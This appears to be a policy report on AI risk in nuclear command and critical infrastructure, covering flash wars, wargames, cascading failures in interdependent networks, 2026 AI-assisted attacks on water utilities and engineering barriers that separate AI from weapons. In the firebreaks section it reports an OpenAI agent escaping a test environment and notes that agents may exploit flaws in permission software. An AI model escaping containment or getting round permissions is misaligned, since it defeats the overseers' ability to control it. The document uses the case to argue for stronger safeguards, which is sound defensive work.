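CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* found some evidence against this in randomised crisis games, run in 2023 with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. Varying what the players knew about a rival's use of AI had no observed effect on their strategy. The games concerned AI across the rival's whole security establishment, though, and a specific warning that the rival could use AI to find every submarine might have had more effect.

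### The crash of 6 May 2010 and the idea of a flash war

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and regained most of the loss almost as fast. The two federal market regulators traced the crash to a program an investment firm was using to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price.

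High-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and passed them back and forth. In one 14-second period, they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, as its owner had instructed. As far as anyone knows, the traders' programs also followed their instructions. Prosecutors later charged a London trader with placing deceptive orders that day, so the regulators' account may be incomplete, but the feedback between the programs is well documented.

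Writers on military AI use the term "flash war" for a similar reaction between automated weapons. For example, one side's patrol drone might point its radar at an enemy drone, which jams the radar. The first drone's software classifies jamming as the start of an attack, so the drone fires, and a nearby enemy battery fires back. All this could happen in a few seconds with each machine following its rules.

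In some ways, a war would be harder to stop or undo than the crash. The futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, after which prices began to recover, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades. Two enemies have no shared institution that can halt them both, and neither can undo the sinking of a ship.

Other differences make a flash war less likely. The trading programs all received the same prices and could act on them immediately without anyone's approval. In a war, missiles take time to arrive, ammunition runs out, and most weapons still need a person to fire them. The comparison therefore fits an exchange of fire between drones or automatic ship defences much better than a whole war. A nuclear exchange would resemble the crash only if both sides had automated their launches. The more realistic danger is that leaders learn of a clash only after people have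 died and the other side has begun to mobilise.

### Wargames on fast machines and vulnerable command

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports a wargame in which human players commanded forces with AI and autonomous systems in a conventional conflict. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. The players also changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve. This resembles the American bomber alert of 1978, except that a player who gives machines more freedom also gives up some of his ability to stop them. The researchers concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. They call the study exploratory, and a single game can show that this kind of escalation is possible but not how often it would happen.

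*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a much larger series of games about cyberattacks on nuclear command. The 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first crisis, the neighbour stirred up a revolt and seized a border region. In the second, it invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

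The researchers told some teams, chosen at random, that they had a cyber weapon that would very probably cut off the neighbour's ability to launch. Some teams also learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them.

| Team's situation | Nuclear alert in first crisis | Used the cyber weapon in second crisis | Used nuclear weapons in second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the weapon, not vulnerable | 41% | 82% | 21% |
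| Has the weapon, vulnerable | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| No weapon, vulnerable | 28% | | 0% |
| No weapon, not vulnerable | 28% | | 0% |

In these games, vulnerability mostly made players more cautious, and confidence was the greater danger, although many analysts had expected states to use their weapons early for fear of losing control of them. In the second crisis, 43 teams planned to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans included the cyber weapon. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without the cyber weapon still included it in their plans.

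Vulnerability also did harm indirectly, because some teams responded to it by automating retaliation or giving launch authority to lower commanders. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the neighbour attacked only the command system, so a cyberattack meant to prevent a nuclear launch could have caused one.

The groups averaged fewer than 30 teams, so 21 per cent is only about six teams. Schneider and colleagues also made the cyber weapon far more effective than a real one is likely to be, and made the two states exactly equal in other respects. Most importantly here, no live opponent responded to the teams' moves, so the games could not show a spiral of the kind Bracken describes. The games also involved a cyber weapon rather than AI. A leader who believed AI had found all of an enemy's launchers might feel the same confidence, but that is an inference.

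### Which dangers depend on capability, links or speed

| Mechanism | AI capability | Links | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that feed each other | Not needed: it happened in 1914 | Essential: each side watches and reacts to the other | Leaves less time to break the cycle |
| Strikes on shared sensors | Not needed, though planning software may propose more of them | Essential: one satellite serves both missions | Leaves less time to ask what the attacker meant |
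| Threats to submarines and mobile missiles | Essential, though a rival's belief in it may be enough | No link to nuclear command needed | Matters because the targets move |
| Flash war | Very little: simple rules are enough | Essential: automated weapons react to each other | Essential |
| Overconfidence in a cyber weapon | Not needed, but AI might help to build one | Essential: a way into the enemy's network | Adds pressure to act before the access disappears |

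Most of these dangers depend on links, which supports the view that connection matters more than capability. The clearest exception is the threat to hidden missiles, which grows as AI gets better at searching for them. But many of the links are between states, or between a state's own conventional and nuclear forces, and removing AI from nuclear command would leave those links in place.

Speed alone cannot cause an escalation spiral, because a spiral requires each side to react to the other. The armies of 1914 started one even though their mobilizations were slow and depended on railway timetables.

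## Critical infrastructure: how failures spread and how they can lead to conflict

An AI system that helps run a power grid or telephone network can harm people directly by causing an outage. An outage can also start a military crisis if a government mistakes it for an enemy attack or loses contact with its own forces. Both dangers depend on what operators let AI do and on how far a failure in one network spreads to others.

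### Advice and direct control

In 2025 and 2026, infrastructure operators seem to have used AI much more for forecasts and maintenance advice than for running equipment, though nobody publishes a full count. The table gives typical uses.

| Sector | Advice to staff | Direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine; warnings of trees near lines | Charging and discharging large batteries |
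| Water | Likely leaks and burst pipes | Pump speeds and chemical doses at some works |
| Transport | Worn rails and train parts; better timings for traffic lights | Driverless taxis; some traffic lights |
| Telecommunications | Equipment likely to fail | Powering down radio masts at quiet times |

Bad maintenance advice usually leads to a wasted trip, but a bad forecast can do more harm, even though the software that makes it controls nothing. Grid operators decide a day ahead which power stations to get ready, and a large steam plant can take many hours to start. If demand turns out far higher than forecast, operators may have to cut off some customers.

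Google's data centres show how easily an AI system that advises staff can be given direct control of equipment. From 2016, software from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and staff decided whether to apply them. In 2018, Google let the software change the settings itself, though its job was otherwise much the same. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors and sent instructions, which a local controller checked against safety limits. Staff could take over at any time.

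### Four kinds of dependence

*Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) sorts the links between infrastructures into four kinds. Penn State World Campus quotes its definitions in a course on health care planning.

- **Physical:** one network needs goods that another supplies. A power station needs coal that comes by rail, and the railway needs electricity.
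- **Cyber:** a network needs information that arrives through computers, as a grid does when its operators control it remotely.
- **Geographic:** one local event can damage both networks. A fire under a bridge might destroy a power line and a fibre-optic cable that have nothing else to do with each other.
- **Logical:** the link is of some other sort, often human decisions. Cheap petrol, for example, fills the roads with holidaymakers.

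Petit and Lewis (2015) explain that Rinaldi and his co-authors also separate dependence, which can run one way, from interdependence, which runs both ways. A water company that uses an AI service to find leaks depends on a data centre, but the data centre may not depend on the water company. If the company also supplies the water that cools the data centre, a failure at either one can bring down the other.

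AI mostly adds cyber dependence. It can also add logical dependence, for instance if many companies use software that starts charging their batteries as soon as the price of electricity falls below a certain level. The batteries would all draw power at the same moment, even though no cable joins their controllers.

### How two networks bring each other down

The best-known model of interdependence comes from Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, which *Nature* published in a later version in 2010. It has two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station needs one particular computer, and that computer needs the station. Within each network, links join the nodes at random. A node works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the main cluster of its own network. The failure spreads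 as follows:

1. Some power stations fail at random, and their computers fail with them.
2. Other stations lose their connection to the main cluster of stations, so they and their computers fail too.
3. The loss of those computers cuts off further computers, whose stations then fail.
4. The second and third steps repeat until no more nodes fail or none are left.

For a single random network with an average of *k* links per node, suppose a fraction *p* of nodes survives the initial failure. The share *s* of those survivors that belong to the main cluster satisfies

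*s* = 1 − e^(−*kps*).

This has a solution above zero only if *kp* is more than one. With four links per node, *p* must be more than 0.25, so the main cluster shrinks gradually as nodes are lost and disappears once about 75 per cent of them are gone.

For two fully interdependent networks with the same average number of links, the equation becomes

*s* = 1 − e^(−*kps*²),

and the fraction of all nodes still working is *ps*². The square appears because a node needs a connection in both networks. It also explains why the collapse is abrupt. When *s* is small, *s*² is far smaller, so the main cluster cannot shrink smoothly to zero. Buldyrev and colleagues show that a solution above zero exists only if *kp* is at least 2.4554. With four links, *p* must be at least 0.614, so the two networks collapse after losing about 39 per cent of their nodes. Just before that point, 31 per cent of nodes still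 work, and just after it none do.

The next table follows the cascade on either side of the threshold, using the model's formulas and four links per node.

| Stage | Still working if 35% fail at first | Still working if 45% fail at first |
|---|---|---|
| After the initial failure | 65% | 55% |
| Stations cut off | 59% | 46% |
| Computers cut off | 51% | 35% |
| Stations cut off | 48% | 28% |
| Computers cut off | 47% | 21% |
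| Stations cut off | 47% | 11% |
| Computers cut off | 46% | 0% |

In a single network, the failures would have stopped at the second row, with 59 or 46 per cent of the nodes still working. An operator who saw only the first few stages would struggle to tell which of the two cascades was under way.

Network designers are commonly advised to include a few nodes with very many links, because these hubs help a single network survive random failures. In the model, hubs make a pair of interdependent networks more vulnerable to such failures, because a hub may rely on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail along with it.

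### Partial dependence and real grids

Few real networks depend on each other completely. In *Interdependent networks*, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) modelled two networks in which only some nodes depend on a node in the other. They found that with weaker dependence, failures still pass back and forth and can still break a network up completely, but its working part shrinks gradually as the initial loss grows instead of collapsing abruptly.

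Their formulas can describe a grid that relies on AI in data centres. Suppose that every data centre needs the grid and has no backup, and that nodes in both networks have four links on average.

| Grid nodes that need a data centre | Initial grid loss at which the data-centre network collapses | Data centres working just before |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | Almost none |
| 21% | 54% | Almost none |
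| 50% | 46% | 17% |
| All | 39% | 31% |

Collapse changes from gradual to abrupt at about 21 per cent. At least in this model, a grid operator could therefore use AI at a fair number of sites and still avoid a sudden collapse.

However, the result depends on the shape of the networks. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) considers nodes on a regular grid, each linked only to its neighbours, which is closer to how power lines cross a country. Two such networks collapse abruptly however weakly they depend on each other. If they depend on each other completely, they collapse after losing about 17 per cent of their nodes, compared with 41 per cent for a single network. But this model lets a node depend on any node in the other network, whereas a real substation often depends on equipment nearby. *Percolation in Interdependent and Interconnected Networks*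 (2011) adds ordinary links between the two networks, which can make the collapse partly abrupt and partly gradual.

Real grids differ from all these models in more basic ways. When a line fails, its electricity shifts to other lines, which may overload and trip hundreds of kilometres away. A small piece of a grid can sometimes keep working after it is cut off, but the models count it as failed. Most substations also have relays that work without a connection to any control room, so losing a computer does not usually shut down a power station.

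These differences can reverse the conclusion. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) simulated power flows as well as connections. In all but the most extreme case, linking the grid more closely to a communications network made it less vulnerable, because operators could use the information to stop a cascade. The percentages above are therefore not forecasts for any real grid. The more useful lesson is that a link is far more dangerous when equipment cannot run without it than when it only helps operators respond.

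### Data centres and the grid

On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. The line's protective equipment tried several times to reconnect it, causing six short voltage dips in 82 seconds. Many of the data centres had power supplies that counted the dips and, after three within a minute, switched to backup power until staff reconnected them by hand.

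The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand almost at once, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the continent's grid standards, found in a review that grid operators had not expected the loss. Voltage and frequency rose, and operators had to bring the voltage back down. The grid kept running, but a bigger loss could have damaged equipment or caused power stations to shut down.

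Each data centre protected itself sensibly, but many followed similar rules at the same moment, and this caused the problem. AI played no part in the decision. The incident also did not complete the loop in the model, because the grid did not need those data centres to run. Even if it had, backup power would have kept the control software working. An outage that lasts until the generators run out of fuel is more worrying, because the software would then fail just when engineers wanted it to help restore power.

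### Many operators and one model

Operators who use the same AI model can fail together even if nothing else connects them. Suppose 100 utilities each serve 1 gigawatt of demand, and their demand forecasts are typically off by 3 per cent. If they all use one model and make the same error, the total error is typically 3 gigawatts. If their errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the total is typically off by only 0.3 gigawatts (3 ÷ √100).

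Say the system keeps 2 gigawatts in reserve. If forecast errors were independent and followed a bell curve, demand would practically never exceed the forecast by more than that, but with one shared error it would do so about one hour in four. Real utilities' errors fall somewhere in between, partly because many utilities already rely on the same weather forecasts.

A utility that tested the shared model on its own territory would find its forecasts as accurate as before. Only someone who compared errors across the whole system would see that the utilities' errors coincide. This makes shared models harder to regulate than a single dangerous machine.

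No shared AI model is known to have caused a large blackout, but faults in other shared software have caused widespread failures. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres. The company withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the machines one by one.

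A smaller case did involve AI. In December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to much of San Francisco, including its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker. This check worked well for one car, but during the outage so many requests arrived at once that the workers fell behind, and some cars blocked junctions while they waited.

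Sharing a model also has advantages. One well-tested model may make fewer mistakes than 100 that operators build themselves, and its developer can correct a fault everywhere at once. A faulty update would spread just as quickly, but operators could prevent much of the harm at little cost by installing updates at a few sites first.

### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

Attackers can deliberately cause several failures at once. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that hackers attacked the operational technology at more than 30 water systems in Minnesota in late July 2026, during the war with Iran. By early August, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions.

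The damage was limited. Sabin writes in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (2026) that the hackers changed the water pressure in some towns, and that officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Sabin also cites a report in *The Telegraph* that Iran-backed hackers caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant without affecting the country's wider supply.

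On 19 August, American agencies warned that unidentified hackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens industrial controllers. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that the scripts looked like legitimate monitoring tools, and that the agencies thought the hackers were probably preparing for later attacks with physical effects. Controllers of this type had played a key part in the water attacks, which suggests that AI may have helped with those attacks but does not show how much.

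British officials grew more worried during the autumn. On 3 November, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called it "highly likely" that AI-powered malware would feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. Martin (2026) notes in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of software flaws AI was uncovering. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers used only known weaknesses, and basic security would have stopped nearly everything the agency had seen.

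The FBI followed on 5 December with a warning that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted several infrastructure sectors since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that hackers had used one automated tool, ARTEX, against energy, healthcare and telecommunications companies, among others. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, and the FBI gave no count of incidents. The warning is good evidence that such attacks are happening but gives little indication of how much harm they do.

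AI lets less skilled people write these attacks in less time and get them to work, but they still need access to the target system. Greig quotes an industrial security specialist who says most owners of controllers exposed to the internet do not know about the exposure, because an outside supplier created it. Taking those controllers off the internet would stop many attacks, however good the attacker's AI was.

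Closing known security gaps may not be enough for long. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC described a "significant step up" on 1 December, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. The test had no planted flaw for them to find.

Defenders are also turning to automation. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI wants automatic containment of AI attacks. Britain has set aside £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. Cutting off a suspicious computer does little harm in an office, but in a waterworks it could stop a pump or leave staff unable to see what the pump is doing. An attacker who understood the defence might trigger it deliberately.

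### How an outage can become a military crisis

The clearest example of an equipment failure that looked like war occurred on 24 November 1961, when Strategic Air Command lost its lines to NORAD and to the missile-warning radar at Thule. The lines supposedly followed separate routes, so officers thought an attack was more likely than several failures at once. They ordered bomber crews to prepare for take-off. A bomber already flying near Thule then reported that the base was intact. All the lines had in fact passed through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

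The overheated motor cut command links and produced a pattern that officers associated with an attack. A fault in AI software that managed traffic for several telephone companies could do both today. The risk would be greatest if military planners had bought lines from different companies to get independent routes, without knowing that the companies used the same software.

Attacks on command links can also affect countries that are not at war. About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, a NATO member. The turbines kept running, and NATO did not treat the incident as an attack on Germany, but it would have found a blackout in the same hour much harder to dismiss.

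Governments often take far longer to identify the cause of a failure than they would have in a crisis to decide how to respond. Western governments formally blamed Russia for the satellite attack about ten weeks after it happened. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, Spain's grid operator soon ruled out an attack on its own systems, but the Spanish government took seven weeks to report that it had found no evidence of an attack anywhere.

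As real attacks become more common, accidental failures look more suspicious. Skinner writes that outages in autumn 2026 hit Microsoft platforms and federal agencies, including the National Security Agency, and that officials attributed most of them to technical faults. But the Agriculture Department reported a cybersecurity incident, so an official would have had some reason to suspect an attack.

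AI may also make real attacks harder to trace. Investigators identify hackers partly by their habits and custom tools, and AI-written scripts could remove some of those clues. Criminals and state-backed groups both use ARTEX, so finding it on a network does little to identify the attacker. The water attacks show how uncertain attribution can be. On 1 August, officials cautioned that they still had no definitive attribution (Ynet, *Iran suspected in cyberattack on US water systems*, 2026). Less than three weeks later, *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) called the attacks Iranian.

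The stakes are high partly because states have linked infrastructure attacks to nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said the United States might consider using them after a significant non-nuclear attack on civilian infrastructure or on nuclear command and warning systems. Such a statement may deter attackers, but it also makes misjudging the cause of an outage more dangerous.

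### Whether such attacks have caused escalation

So far, governments have mostly responded to cyberattacks on infrastructure with restraint. Hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, and Ukraine blamed Russia but did not respond with a military attack. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Kreps and Schneider found that Americans surveyed were much less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack that did the same damage. Their answers are consistent with how governments have acted, though surveys are only a rough guide to what a president would do.

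There are exceptions during wars. In May 2019, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using. The two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes, so the bombing added little to the conflict.

There is no public evidence that an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure has caused a military escalation. Sabin and Greig describe warnings, investigations and proposed laws after the attacks of summer 2026, but no military response. But the United States was already at war with Iran, so it would be hard to tell whether a particular strike was retaliation for the water attacks. The disruption was also slight, and nobody knows whether a government would show the same restraint if an attack killed hundreds of people or cut off part of its nuclear command.

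## What separation requires in engineering

Governments often promise to keep AI away from nuclear weapons, and regulators ask for much the same in power stations and waterworks, but nobody can check whether they have succeeded without a definition of "away". Decoupling means removing or weakening the links between an AI system and force, infrastructure or strategic decisions, so that its errors cannot pass along them unchecked. Counting the barriers on these links makes decoupling testable. For example, an AI system is decoupled to level three if every path from its output to a weapon or a piece of industrial equipment passes at least three independent barriers. A ministry might ask for one barrier on a water pump and three on a missile.

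A barrier is anything that stops a wrong output unless the barrier itself fails. Examples are the lack of a cable between two systems, a locked safe, and an officer with his own evidence. Two barriers are independent if no single fault defeats both. The test assumes that the AI is already wrong. This is strict, but it means the inspector doesn't have to estimate how often the AI makes mistakes, which nobody can measure for missile warning.

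### Counting failures in an invented warning chain

Engineers apply the test by drawing every path and looking for the smallest set of failures that would open one. Bell Laboratories developed this method, called fault-tree analysis, in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the American Minuteman missile.

A hypothetical small nuclear state keeps its missiles in silos and plans to use them only in retaliation. Its warning officers receive attack assessments from one AI model that processes all its satellite and radar data. To save time, planners put the model on the same network as the system that sends launch orders, so that its assessments could fill in part of each order. That system also stores the launch codes, and it sends a prepared order if the leader does not respond within five minutes of a reported attack. The missile crews obey any order with a valid code, so they cannot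 stop a false order that carries one.

When the model goes wrong, its output can reach the missiles in three ways.

| Path | The one failure that opens it |
|---|---|
| Officers pass on a false report, and the leader orders retaliation | The officers believe the screen, their only evidence |
| A faulty message crosses the network, and the order system sends it out with a code | The firewall between the two systems lets it through |
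| The five-minute timer runs out | The telephone line to the leader is dead |

The leader knows only what the officers tell him, so he is not a second barrier on the first path. The state's system is therefore decoupled only to level one.

The engineers first delete the timer, because removing a path entirely means they don't have to build barriers on it. They remove every connection between the model and the order system and move the codes to a safe, from which an officer has to copy them by hand. One crew sees unprocessed satellite pictures, and another crew in a different building sees unprocessed radar echoes. The officer may open the safe only if both crews report missiles. Finally, the engineers fit locks that prevent a launch until instruments detect a nuclear explosion on the state's own territory.

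A false report can now cause a launch only if the satellite crew is wrong (S), the radar crew is wrong (R) and the explosion detectors are wrong (D). A stray message can do so only if someone has reconnected the networks (N), someone has left a copy of the codes on the order system (C) and the detectors are wrong. Writing "and" as multiplication and "or" as addition, a mistaken launch requires

SRD + NCD.

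Each term contains three failures, so the design seems to pass at level three. But then an inspector notices that both crews' displays run the same software and receive updates on the same night. One faulty update (U) could put imaginary missiles on both screens. Either crew can now be wrong for its own reasons or because of the update, so the first term becomes

(S + U)(R + U)D = SRD + UD.

The other terms, SUD and RUD, drop out because U and D together are enough without S or R. The smallest set now contains two failures. The engineers buy the displays from different suppliers and update them on different days, which removes U and raises the smallest set to three.

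The number of barriers does not give the probability that a wrong output gets through. Three independent barriers that each fail one time in five would let a wrong output through once in 125 times, which is eight times as often as a single barrier that fails once in 1,000. But an inspector can count barriers from drawings and a walk round the building, without waiting for anything to go wrong. The count also helps show how far an AI system has become a single point of failure, which CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, treats as a key factor in nuclear risk.

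Paths missing from the diagrams are a bigger problem. The roughly 250 American NC3 systems form more than 31,000 possible pairs, and two systems may share a cooling unit or a contractor's laptop. Shanahan wrote in 2025 that no current model or simulation can fully capture NC3 in a real crisis. He thinks exercises and wargames are crucial but not enough. The analysis can therefore show that a design is unsafe by finding one short path, but it cannot fully prove safety.

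### Barriers that stop messages

No software fault can reverse a one-way data link, which is usually an optical fibre with a light source at one end, a light sensor at the other and no fibre back. If a power station sends its readings to an AI system this way, the system cannot send anything back through the link, however capable it is. The receiver can't signal that data is missing, so the sender has to repeat everything. The link does not stop an employee from carrying in a file on a memory stick, and it does not check what travels in the permitted direction. The lack of checking matters most in a warning system, because the AI's reports have to reach the officers.

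Separate communication channels keep a fault in the AI's network from corrupting or delaying orders. This protection fails if the channels' routes meet somewhere unexpected, as they did at a relay station in Colorado in 1961.

The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* bases its case for minimum permissions on a recent breach in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and reached outside infrastructure. The breach shows that a developer's assurances about a model's behaviour are not sufficient, though, as the article acknowledges, it does not show that a language model could get into nuclear command systems. The article calls for several layers of firebreaks, which are barriers that stop a chain of automated actions until a separate condition is met. Permissions are among the weaker firebreaks because software enforces them, and a capable agent may find a flaw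 in it. They also do not prevent errors within the permitted task, so a model allowed only to report missiles can still report missiles that do not exist.

Weapon locks that require a code held elsewhere block orders from any person or machine that lacks the code. They work well against an AI system that malfunctions or intrudes, provided nobody stores the code on a computer the system can reach. They do not help if the person who holds the code has been deceived.

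The two-person rule has the same limit. In a Minuteman launch capsule, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second capsule must also send the command, and other crews in the squadron can cancel it. These safeguards protect very well against one person who is mad, bribed or careless. But the officers check whether the order is genuine, not whether the attack is real, so the rule does not stop a genuine order based on a false alarm.

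### Barriers that give people evidence and time

A sensor display that bypasses the AI lets officers check the AI's report against the raw data. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had a direct display of satellite data in 1980, which helped to expose the faulty chip. Such a display can catch errors in the AI's interpretation, but not sensor errors like the one caused by sunlit clouds in 1983. Officers must also be able to read it. Those who have relied on the AI's summary for ten years may not know what a real launch looks like in the raw data, and modern satellites may produce more data than a crew can follow. The crews should also report before they hear from each other, so that neither report influences the other.

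An enforced delay holds back an action for a fixed time. A bank's time lock, for example, prevents anyone on the premises from opening the vault early, whatever a robber says to them, so it protects against persuasion as well as haste. In a power grid, engineers can limit how fast an AI system may change a setting, which gives staff time to notice a mistake. A delay helps only if someone looks at new evidence before it ends. In nuclear command, the delay cannot be longer than the warning time unless the state is willing to absorb an attack before responding.

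### A simple controller in charge of a complex one

Where machines have to act too fast for people, engineers can put a simple controller in charge of a complex one. In the arrangement the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, the complex controller runs the equipment in normal conditions, while the simple one monitors the equipment and takes over before it becomes dangerous. Engineers can prove that the simple controller works, and they don't need to prove anything about the complex one. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight-control software has a backup based on the well-proven rules of the older 747.

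The difficult part is deciding when the simple controller should override the AI. Suppose an AI system controls the flow of fuel into a tank that overflows at 500 centimetres. At full flow, the level rises 2 centimetres a minute. The controller checks the level once a minute, and the valve takes three minutes to close, so fuel could keep flowing for up to four minutes after the level passes the controller's limit. That limit can therefore be no higher than 492 centimetres (500 − 2 × 4). The AI controls the flow until the level reaches the limit, when the controller closes the valve regardless of the AI's instructions. The local controller at DeepMind similarly checks the AI's cooling instructions against safety limits.

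This works because a tank has a safe state, with the valve shut, and a simple rule for recognising danger. Missile warning has neither, because suppressing a report is safe if the alarm is false but could be disastrous if it is real, and there is no simple rule for distinguishing the two. The best engineering safeguard against an unreliable AI system is therefore available for much of the world's infrastructure but not for the most important decision, how to respond to a missile warning.

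### Safety functions in industrial plant

Chemical works and refineries take the separation further. Besides the ordinary control system, the tank would have a safety system with its own level switch, logic and valve. The ordinary system could use any software the owner likes, because the safety system shuts off the flow even if that software is completely wrong.

Separate equipment can still fail without anyone noticing. At the Buncefield fuel depot north of London in December 2005, the gauge on a petrol tank stuck, a known fault that had occurred 14 times in little more than three months. An independent switch should then have stopped the flow, but it had been useless for some time because staff had not fitted a padlock that held part of it in position. The tank overflowed, and the explosion that followed injured 43 people.

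The main international standard for such systems is IEC 61508, which covers functional safety, meaning safety that depends on equipment responding correctly. It requires engineers either to separate ordinary control from safety functions or to treat both as safety equipment. If the ordinary controller isn't built to the standard, engineers may not claim that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The safety system has to provide the rest of the protection.

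The standard grades safety functions from level one to level four. A level-one function that is needed only occasionally must fail less than one time in ten when it is needed, and a level-four function less than one time in 10,000. Much of the difficulty with AI lies in showing that it meets these limits. To be 95 per cent confident of a failure rate below one in ten, engineers need about 30 realistic tests without a failure, and for one in 10,000 they need about 30,000. With conventional software, they can supplement the tests by reading and analysing the code, which is rarely possible with a learned model. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 hardly discusses AI. In a table of software techniques, it lists the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" for levels two to four, which means an engineer who uses it anyway has to justify the choice.

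ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, gives more detailed advice but sets no requirements. It classifies AI by how it relates to the safety function.

| Usage level | Where the AI is | Example in the fuel depot |
|---|---|---|
| A | In the safety system while it runs | A model decides when to shut the emergency valve |
| B | Only in the development of the safety system | Engineers use a model to help write the shut-off program |
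| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A model controls normal filling |
| D | Outside it, and separated well enough to have no effect on it | A model forecasts petrol sales on an office computer |

They also classify the AI by whether engineers can develop it under existing safety standards, can make up the shortfall with known extra methods, or have no adequate methods. A large neural network in the safety system would be the hardest case on both scales.

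Level D is the closest thing in these documents to full decoupling. The risk at Level C is easy to underestimate. Suppose a tank's safety system fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act. If the old controller lets the tank get too full once a year, an overflow happens about once in 1,000 years. An AI controller that saves money by keeping the tank nearly full might require the safety system to act once a week, and then an overflow happens about once in 19 years. The safety equipment is as reliable as before, and an owner who checked only that the AI had no connection to it would miss the increase in overflows.

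### The joint guidance of December 2025

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the United States, Australia, Britain and Germany, published advice for infrastructure operators titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The lead American agency was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. The agencies also list tighter coupling of actions as a cause of cascading failure, which is consistent with Perrow's argument.

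Several of the agencies' recommendations match the barriers above. Plants should push data out to an AI system instead of giving it lasting access to their networks. Any process that uses AI should be able to go back to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should limit how much AI can control equipment without a person involved, and staff should learn to check its output against other evidence, such as a temperature sensor, a voltage reading or what they can see and hear. Before any of this, the agencies want owners to ask whether their existing technology would do the job.

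They illustrate this last step with an invented plant whose owner wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and hopes to reduce downtime by a quarter. The owner also requires that data collection never use more than 80 per cent of the network's capacity, and that false alarms be rare enough not to wear out the staff. Both conditions address harm that even a purely advisory system could do, by crowding out other network traffic or distracting the people who run the plant.

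The guidance is most useful for equipment with built-in AI. Suppliers have begun to sell industrial devices of this kind, some of which need an internet connection to work. CISA and its partners tell buyers to insist that suppliers disclose the AI features, let the operator turn them off and say whether the device can run without constant access to the supplier's cloud. A large power company can probably get such terms, but a town waterworks with three employees will usually have to take what the supplier offers. Small waterworks like this were among the victims of the 2026 attacks.

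### Firebreaks and a proposed US framework

No comparable public guidance exists for nuclear command. The Arms Control Association in Washington, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network are trying to fill part of the gap. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes their joint project, which the Carnegie Corporation of New York funds. The partners think existing recommendations are "tentative and scattershot" and have promised a menu of specific measures. They plan to test the measures for the United States in tabletop exercises, then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the same measures would work there.

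The menu does not seem to be public yet, but the partners have a sound reason for wanting one. Most policy so far has aimed to keep a "human in the loop", which they argue cannot prevent every kind of accident. On the first path of the invented warning chain, for example, human officers passed the report to a human leader who gave the order, and one failure was still enough to cause an accident.

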